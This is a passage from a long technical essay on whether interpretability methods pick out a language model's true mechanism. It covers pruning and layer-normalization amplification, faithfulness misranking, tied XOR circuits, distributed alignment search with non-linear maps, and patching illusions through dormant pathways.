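The replication used zero ablation for these tests because it gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation in Gao and colleagues' method. Its author later suggested that mean ablation might have given more faithful but larger circuits, with about 100 components for choosing between "he" and "she". The tests therefore show that pruning can fail in these ways, but not how often it does under the original method.

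### The layer normalization loophole

Layer normalization is one reason pruning can make a weak signal look strong. It divides the final residual stream by its overall size before the model computes its logits. Pruning removes most of what goes into the residual stream, so the divisor shrinks and whatever remains is amplified.

Suppose ten components each push the total by 0.4 towards the right word, for a combined push of 4, while everything else adds 8 in a perpendicular direction. The size of the total is √(4² + 8²), or about 8.9. A pruned circuit keeps only one of the ten components and very little else.

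| Run | Push towards the right word | Everything else | Divisor | Push after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 0.45 |
| Pruned circuit | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Pruned circuit with the original divisor | 0.4 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 0.04 |

The one remaining component has a stronger effect on the answer than all ten had in the full model. A search that rewards small circuits will therefore tend to drop the other nine.

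The last row shows the remedy: save the divisors from the full model's run and use them in the pruned one. In the replication, this made circuits with the same loss much larger, so pruning had been benefiting from the loophole. On same-gender prompts, circuits from the larger model generalized better with the saved divisors, but circuits from a smaller model generalized worse. Each set of 100 runs shared one choice of settings, so either result may partly reflect a lucky or unlucky choice.

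Closing the loophole doesn't stop a search from finding the wrong rule, because a circuit can follow the wrong rule without amplifying anything. Gao and colleagues' method has a second source of amplification. After pruning, it fits a scale and a shift to the circuit's logits, because the pruned models are often badly calibrated. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

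### Ablating in random or adversarial combinations

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition responded to the replication by attributing the problem to ablating everything outside the circuit completely and at once, which lets a search choose which components to remove so that the side effects cancel. The researcher argued that this would be much harder if the circuit had to work with random or adversarial subsets of the other components switched on, and that there would then be no need to fix the divisors.

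The argument is plausible for the failures above. With many other components on, the running total is closer to its normal size, so normalization amplifies weak signals less. The circuit's components also receive more normal inputs, which would expose a component that works only in its new role. But keeping the other components on wouldn't exclude the opposite-gender rule if the model contained a robust circuit for it, because the prompts would still fit both rules.

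Random ablation may not be enough. Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed VPD, pruned its pieces for the prompt "The princess lost", after which their model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Keeping only six pieces raised that probability to 0.895, but an adversary could reduce it to below 0.0005. Pruning with random masks kept 14 pieces and failed the adversarial test just as badly. Pruning against the adversary kept 150 pieces for this one word, which loses most of the simplicity that makes a small circuit appealing. Neither their paper nor the replication tests adversarial pruning on weight-sparse models.

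### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

The replication mostly concerns circuits pruned to produce correct answers. Geng and colleagues tested faithfulness itself, including on circuits from ACDC and EAP. They point out that ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, an effect they call context distortion. A circuit may then score well because it suits the altered inputs, even if another circuit is closer to what the intact model does.

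They measure two things for each circuit *C* of a model *M*:

*F*(*C*) = −(average KL divergence between *M* and *C*), on one set of prompts

*Q*(*C*) = share of answers on which *C* agrees with *M*, on new prompts

Two circuits *A* and *B* are misranked if *Q*(*A*) > *Q*(*B*) but *F*(*B*) > *F*(*A*). A search that chose by faithfulness would return *B*, although *A* agrees with the model more often. On the greater-than task, *Q* instead measures whether the year is valid. Geng and colleagues always measure *Q* by resampling, whichever ablation they use for *F*.

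They ran each of four search methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks, four with published circuits and ten from InterpBench. To compare circuits of equal size, they trimmed every result to the size of the reference circuit (963 connections for indirect object identification). The table shows the percentage of circuit pairs that were misranked on the four tasks with published circuits. The figures in brackets show how many percentage points of agreement the higher-scoring circuit lost on average in those pairs.

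| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 (1.8) | 23.1 (2.6) | 44.1 (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.1) | 46.2 (1.5) | 37.6 (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6 (0.9) | 25.2 (1.3) | 39.9 (1.4) |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 13.2 (2.0) | 18.8 (4.3) | 42.9 (11.8) |

Misranking also occurred without a search. Geng and colleagues made variants of the reference circuits by swapping some of their components for others from outside the circuit. Under resampling, 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs were misranked, depending on the task. Replacing KL divergence with the difference in logits or probability didn't solve the problem. Under resampling, the three scores misranked 16% to 18% of pairs among the circuits discovered for the four published tasks.

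### Whether misranked means wrong

Most of the reversals under resampling are small. Across the four tasks, 959 of 5,316 pairs were misranked. The median loss was 0.67 points, and only 36 of the 959 losses reached 5 points. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300.

Differences this small can arise by chance, and Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference when they calculated the rates. If two equally good circuits each disagreed with the model on 2% of answers, independently, their measured agreement would typically differ by about one percentage point. Faithfulness also ranked most pairs correctly. Excluding the 822 pairs with equal agreement, it misranked about 21%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

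Agreement and KL divergence also measure different things, so a reversal doesn't always mean that selecting for faithfulness gave a bad result. Suppose a model divides its probability between "Mary" and "John" on two prompts. The table shows the probability of "Mary".

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Agreement with model | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.52 | | |
| Circuit *A* | 0.60 | 0.51 | 100% | 0.113 |
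| Circuit *B* | 0.90 | 0.49 | 50% | 0.001 |

This pair counts as misranked because *B* has better KL divergence but worse agreement. Yet *B* follows the model's probabilities much more closely, and its one disagreement comes from a near tie. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change near a tie can flip an answer.

The reversals under zero ablation are harder to dismiss, since 506 of 2,192 involve a loss of at least 5 points. But *Q* is measured by resampling, so these cases compare a score under zero ablation with agreement under resampling. The retests of the indirect object circuit showed that the best circuit can depend on the ablation. Some of these reversals may therefore reflect a difference between the two tests, both of which distort the circuit's inputs. *Q* never measures a circuit in its normal context, because resampling replaces everything outside the circuit.

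Tests on the InterpBench models show that a high *Q* is weak evidence of having found the model's mechanism. On all ten tasks, EAP-IG's circuits had average agreement at least as high as the known circuit's. On one task, the known circuit scored 97.8% and all 30 of EAP-IG's distinct circuits scored 100%. At most one of those 30 can be identical to the known circuit. Some of the others may still contain the whole mechanism, because the known circuits include every outgoing connection from their components, some of which are unnecessary. But *Q* can't distinguish a harmless substitution from a different mechanism. Geng and colleagues accept this limit and say they have shown a failure measured against the model's behaviour, not against the identity of its mechanism.

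### The restoration test

To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the circuits' normal inputs. Each pair had to have a loss of at least 0.5 points and be misranked on both sets of prompts. The average loss was 3.4 points.

For each pair, they chose some of the components receiving replaced signals and restored the signals from the intact model's run on the same prompt. They tried ten selections at each of five sizes, from 80% down to 5% of the eligible components. A pair counted as repaired if at least one selection reversed the faithfulness ranking on both sets of prompts.

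| Share of components with restored inputs | Pairs repaired, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 92 |
| 40% | 87 |
| 20% | 82 |
| 10% | 66 |
| 5% | 60 |
| Any level | 96 |

The repairs usually carried over to the second set of prompts, so they didn't just fit the first. At the 5% level, restoring the inputs of a single component was typically enough. This is good evidence that the replaced signals can determine which of two circuits scores higher.

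The restoration result is weaker evidence that context distortion specifically favours worse circuits, because Geng and colleagues didn't try restoration on correctly ranked pairs. Restoring signals might reverse correct rankings just as often, which would mean that it only reshuffles the scores. A sample containing only mistakes can't rule this out, because every reversal in it looks like a repair. Reshuffling is a real possibility at the 80% level, where both circuits receive mostly normal inputs. Their outputs should then move closer to the full model's, and the small difference that remains could favour either circuit.

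The number of attempts makes this control more important. If each attempt had a 10% chance of reversing a ranking, and attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would succeed 99.5% of the time. The real attempts weren't independent, and many pairs needed far fewer than 50. Still, only running the same procedure on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses those rankings too. Geng and colleagues also didn't measure agreement again after restoring the signals. They note that restored signals may supply information that the circuit wouldn't compute itself.

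### Tests that could settle the matter

The easiest next step would be to run the restoration procedure on correctly ranked pairs. If it repaired 96% of misranked pairs but reversed only a few correct ones, context distortion would convincingly explain the mistakes.

That still wouldn't show whether a search finds the right mechanism. Testing that requires a model whose mechanism is known. InterpBench's training method could produce a model that chooses a pronoun by the first person's gender, with enough spare components that pruning could instead build a rule that chooses the gender opposite the second person's. Experimenters would prune the model using only prompts with two people of different genders, where both rules give the same answer, and compare task loss, ordinary faithfulness, faithfulness with the original divisors, and adversarial ablation.

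For each objective, researchers would run the search for increasing lengths of time and measure how much of the known circuit it recovers, whether the components behave as they do in the intact model, and whether the circuit predicts the model's answers on same-gender prompts. They should also run the same searches on nonsense tasks and on models with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for testing explanations against explicit alternatives of this kind, because even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

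Optimizing faithfulness would be finding the mechanism if all three results improved along with the score. If the score kept rising after they stopped improving, the search would be raising the score without getting closer to the mechanism. If that happened under ordinary but not adversarial ablation, the remedy would be a stricter ablation. If it happened under both, the search would need more varied prompts or evidence from outside the score, such as the list-closing errors that Gao and colleagues predicted.

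## Do the criteria pick out one explanation?

Even if an objective never ranks a worse explanation above a better one, several explanations can tie for the top score. The search then returns one of them, and which one depends on incidental choices, such as the random seed or the order in which ACDC tests connections. This is harmless if the tied explanations differ only in wording or in an unnecessary connection. But if they describe different algorithms, the search's output looks like a finding even though the choice of algorithm was arbitrary.

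Such a tie is easy to construct. XOR (exclusive or) is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. Suppose a network computes it with four neurons, each of which is either on or off:

| Neuron | On when | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least one input is true | +1 |
| 2 | Both inputs are true | −1 |
| 3 | Only A is true | +1 |
| 4 | Only B is true | +1 |

The network outputs "true" if the total is above 0.5. Neurons 1 and 2 compute "at least one, but not both", while neurons 3 and 4 compute "only A, or only B". With either pair zero-ablated, the network still gets all four possible inputs right. Six of the 16 subsets of neurons are perfectly accurate, and the two smallest are these pairs, so preferring small circuits doesn't decide between them. Both pairs fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test, and the only accurate subset that passes is the whole network.

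### Enumerating every circuit

Ties also occur in trained networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarizes work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who trained small networks on Boolean functions and exhaustively listed the valid explanations. When they first found a circuit and then worked out what algorithm it implements, they found multiple circuits that made no errors and multiple valid interpretations of a single circuit. When they instead started with an algorithm and looked for a part of the network that matched it, they found that multiple algorithms matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

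The search checked every candidate, so a better search would not have removed the ties. But ties are likely in this setting because a function such as XOR has only four inputs to match. A language model can be tested on thousands of prompts, which rule out more candidates, but it also has vastly more candidate circuits.

A researcher posting on LessWrong as unruly abstractions repeated the exercise on a small XOR network and tried to break the tie with stricter tests. The two leading candidates, circuits 34 and 44, both reproduced the network's behaviour under noise and on inputs outside the usual range. *Poking and Editing the Circuits* describes the next test, which changed the value of one neuron and compared the circuit's response with the network's. Circuit 34 followed the network slightly more closely when the new value was within the normal range. Extreme values inside the circuits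 were uninformative, probably because they pushed the neurons to their limits, where most circuits behave alike. Extreme values in neurons outside the circuits changed the network's output, and every candidate failed that test.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* swapped activations between runs on different inputs. Several circuits got perfect scores both for restoring the original answer and for breaking it when altered. Two stricter tests measured whether the rest of the network could restore the answer without the circuit, and whether altering the rest of the network broke the answer. Circuit 34 scored best on both. But circuit 34 is only a set of neurons, and several ways of wiring them together got the same scores. Some of these wirings don't contain one another, so they differ by more than a few unnecessary connections. The stricter tests therefore narrowed the choice of explanation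 in this network but still left more than one.

### Testing a network against a stated algorithm

A search that starts with an algorithm needs a score for how well the network matches it, usually interchange intervention accuracy. An experimenter changes one variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the two give the same answer.

One simple algorithm for indirect object identification has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. The algorithm outputs the other person. In the Mary sentence, the giver is John, who is named second, so the answer is "Mary". In a sentence where Alice and Tom go to the store and Alice gives the drink, the giver is named first. If the algorithm processes the Mary sentence with the variable's value from the Alice sentence, its answer changes to "John". If some part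 of the network holds this variable, copying that part's activation from the Alice run into the Mary run should change the network's answer to "John" too. The score is the share of swaps on which the network gives the algorithm's answer, as in MIB's test for the carried 1.

The variable may be spread over many neurons, so the experimenter also has to find it. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, does this by optimization. It uses an invertible map φ, which turns an activation *h* into an equally long list of new coordinates and assigns *k* of them to the variable. A swap replaces those *k* coordinates and then reverses the map:

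*h*′ = φ⁻¹(*k* coordinates of φ(*h*\_source), the other coordinates of φ(*h*\_base))

Here the base is the Mary sentence and the source is the Alice sentence. Gradient descent adjusts φ to minimize

−Σ log *p*(*y* | base prompt, *h*′)

where *y* is the algorithm's answer after the swap. In the original method, φ can only rotate or reflect the activation space, so each coordinate is a direction, like a feature.

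Causal scrubbing, a related test that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, checks whether a model performs as well after a change that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that a head registers only whether the giver came first or second. Replacing the head's output with its output on any other prompt with the same order should then leave the model's performance unchanged. A drop in performance counts against the hypothesis, but passing doesn't rule out other hypotheses that would also pass. A hypothesis that every detail of the prompt matters allows replacements only from identical prompts, so it always passes even though it explains nothing.

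### Maps that can match anything

Rotations are a restriction that the definition of a match doesn't require. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens without it. They prove that if φ can be any invertible map, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
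- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The second assumption means that an activation identifies the input it came from. The third means that for any answer the algorithm gives after a swap, some activation makes the network give the same answer. A flexible enough map can therefore work like a lookup table that matches each combination of swapped coordinates to an activation that produces the required answer. The network then matches the algorithm on every swap, even if it computes nothing like the algorithm's variable. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, since the map needs perfect information about the network.

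The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network. In one of their tasks, a network receives four vectors and must decide whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. With rotations, two plausible algorithms fitted a trained network well in its early layers and much worse in the third, which looks like evidence about where the network does the computation. With the flexible map, both algorithms fitted nearly perfectly at every layer. The most complex maps even scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

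They then tried indirect object identification on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task. The flexible map still matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for all of them when their weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task, so the evidence for them is only experimental. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start.

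A search could therefore game this score just by making the map more flexible, though greater flexibility did not always help. A third algorithm for the vector task, which copies the first vector and computes everything else in one step, stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map still being too small. In the language models, the maps worked on new prompts made from familiar names but had low accuracy on names absent from training, so testing on new names would have shown that those maps did not generalize.

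Keeping φ linear is the obvious safeguard. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability and approached 100% only at the end of training. But the score sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map was also learning some of the task. The restriction is justified only if the model stores the variable linearly, which the test assumes and so can't establish.

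### Patching through a dormant pathway

A single direction can mislead too, even though it is the simplest linear case. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. The network copies its input *x* to the first and third units, leaves the second at 0, and computes

output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit)

The output is therefore always *x*. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but nothing reads it. The second is dormant, because it could change the output but never varies. Suppose *x* is 1, and an experimenter patches in values from a run where *x* is 5:

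| What the experimenter patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| An equal mixture of the first and second | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching the third unit, which carries the signal. Along the mixed direction, the difference between the two runs comes entirely from the disconnected unit. Adding that difference back along the same direction also moves the dormant unit from 0 to 2, which changes the output.

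A transformer's MLP layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues studied the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction there that seemed to carry the order of the names, and another in the residual stream, the model's running total. They patched between prompts that differed only in that order.

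| What the experimenters patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the giver |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model came to favour the giver's name on average. Patching one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect by itself, eliminated most of the direction's effect. If the direction carried the order of the names, its disconnected part should not have mattered. The search had created a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and this pathway made the model behave as the hypothesis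 predicted.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that this definition of an illusion would also reject intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the examples in real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit network gives some support to the first argument, because there is no mathematical reason to prefer its original axes. If we rotate the axes so that the mixed direction becomes one of them, that direction carries the whole signal from input to output, and the third unit becomes a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one.

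Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this about their toy network, but note that the same rotation in a real transformer would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They accept that the MLP could in principle contain two real signals that cancel, but think this unlikely because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. Their case is strong if components are natural units of the model's computation, but someone who rejects that assumption can still regard the mixed direction as real.

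### Different circuits with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* takes a more optimistic view of ties, arguing that circuits that look different may carry out the same computation. In its copying task, a model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors, and the first five words again, and should then produce the sixth. The rule is the same for rare and common words, so the experimenters varied only how often the words occurred in the training text. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. Three runs per condition produced 75 circuits.

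The circuits differed a lot. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. Changing the band therefore added very little to the difference that came from repeating the search with new words.

To test whether band-specific connections did band-specific work, the experimenters took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. They then calculated

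transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the original condition

In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others. Transfer efficiency was therefore 97%, and it was at least 81% in every model. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, it was 94% to 99%. On the copying task, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four larger models.

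A control experiment showed that this method can detect a real difference. The experimenters trained small transformers to copy the answer from the prompt after one cue and recall it from a memorized table after another. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits from repeated runs on the same rule transferred almost perfectly, but connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −6%.

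These results are good evidence that the model doesn't have one copying mechanism for rare words and another for common ones. They are weaker evidence that all 75 circuits describe one mechanism per model. In the XOR example, each pair of neurons works on every input, so transfer would be perfect even though the pairs follow different logic. The control can't rule out a case like this, because its two rules apply to different prompts.

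The removal tests partly close this gap. Ablating any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, whereas ablating either pair in the XOR network leaves a working pair behind. The models therefore don't seem to contain a second, wholly separate route. But the circuits share essential connections, so removing one also damages the others. The models may still have several routes through the parts that differ.

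The experimenters also copied the residual stream at the prediction position from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band. This is weak evidence about how the model found the answer, because the swaps that gave these figures were made late in the network (at layer 11 of 12 in one model), when the activation may already contain the answer.

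*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that a single discovered circuit doesn't uniquely identify the mechanism. It recommends doing at least three runs and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs on the same band, so a single run mixes stable structure with many interchangeable connections.

The score also depends on whether the experimenter ablates components or connections, as it did in the retests of the indirect object circuit. Accuracy was up to 85 points higher when the experimenters kept every outgoing connection from the components in the shared core than when they kept only the connections ACDC had selected.

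### Usefulness and simplicity as tie-breakers

Another response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. If two explanations both let an engineer predict what a model will do and control it, the engineer may have no reason to choose between them. For example, Pando's agents could predict decisions without learning which components produced them, which is enough for some purposes.

However, tied explanations can differ in what they imply about controlling the model. Someone who explains the XOR network by neurons 1 and 2 would expect it to fail if neuron 1 were removed, but neurons 3 and 4 keep every answer correct. Usefulness can therefore break a tie if the test includes the edits people intend to make. It can't distinguish explanations that imply the same results for all of those edits, so anyone who wants to understand the model, as well as predict and control it, still wouldn't know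 which explanation to accept.

Simplicity is the other common tie-breaker. For a search over maps, it could enter the objective as a penalty:

*S* = interchange intervention accuracy − λ × number of layers in φ

Suppose a one-layer map scores 0.80 and an eight-layer map scores 1.00, before subtracting a penalty of λ per layer. If λ is 0.01, the eight-layer map scores higher, 0.92 to 0.79. If λ is 0.05, the one-layer map scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to make this trade-off. They note that researchers never settled the same problem for probes, which are small models that predict a variable from a network's activations. Their results still give some support to preferring simpler maps, because these came to fit the 410-million-parameter model only as it trained, while complex maps fitted it from the start. But trained networks are not necessarily simple.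 GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads that a simpler design would leave out.

### What each side would accept

If exhaustive searches on known circuits repeatedly ended with the known explanation, that would be strong evidence that the criteria can pick out one explanation. Researchers would have to fix the tests beforehand and count explanations that differ only in labels as the same. The XOR enumeration has come closest, finding one set of neurons but several possible wirings. Repeating it on networks with planted wiring would show whether a further test can tell the wirings apart.

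The decisive test of whether different circuits share a mechanism would be to ablate the connections in which two circuits differ, first those of one circuit, then those of the other, then both sets. If the model still performed the task after either ablation but not after both, it would have parallel routes. A further test of their intermediate variables would be needed to show whether those routes follow the same algorithm. Claims based on alignment maps are easier to test. The same search should fail on random networks, and the maps it finds in trained networks should also work for new names.

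People who care only about prediction and control should change their minds if two explanations with equally good records implied different edits to a real model and only one edit worked. To test whether simplicity is a good way to choose between tied explanations, researchers could collect ties for InterpBench models and check whether the simplest explanation matches the known circuit more often than one chosen at random. A positive result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because most of those circuits come from short programs, which already favour simple explanations.
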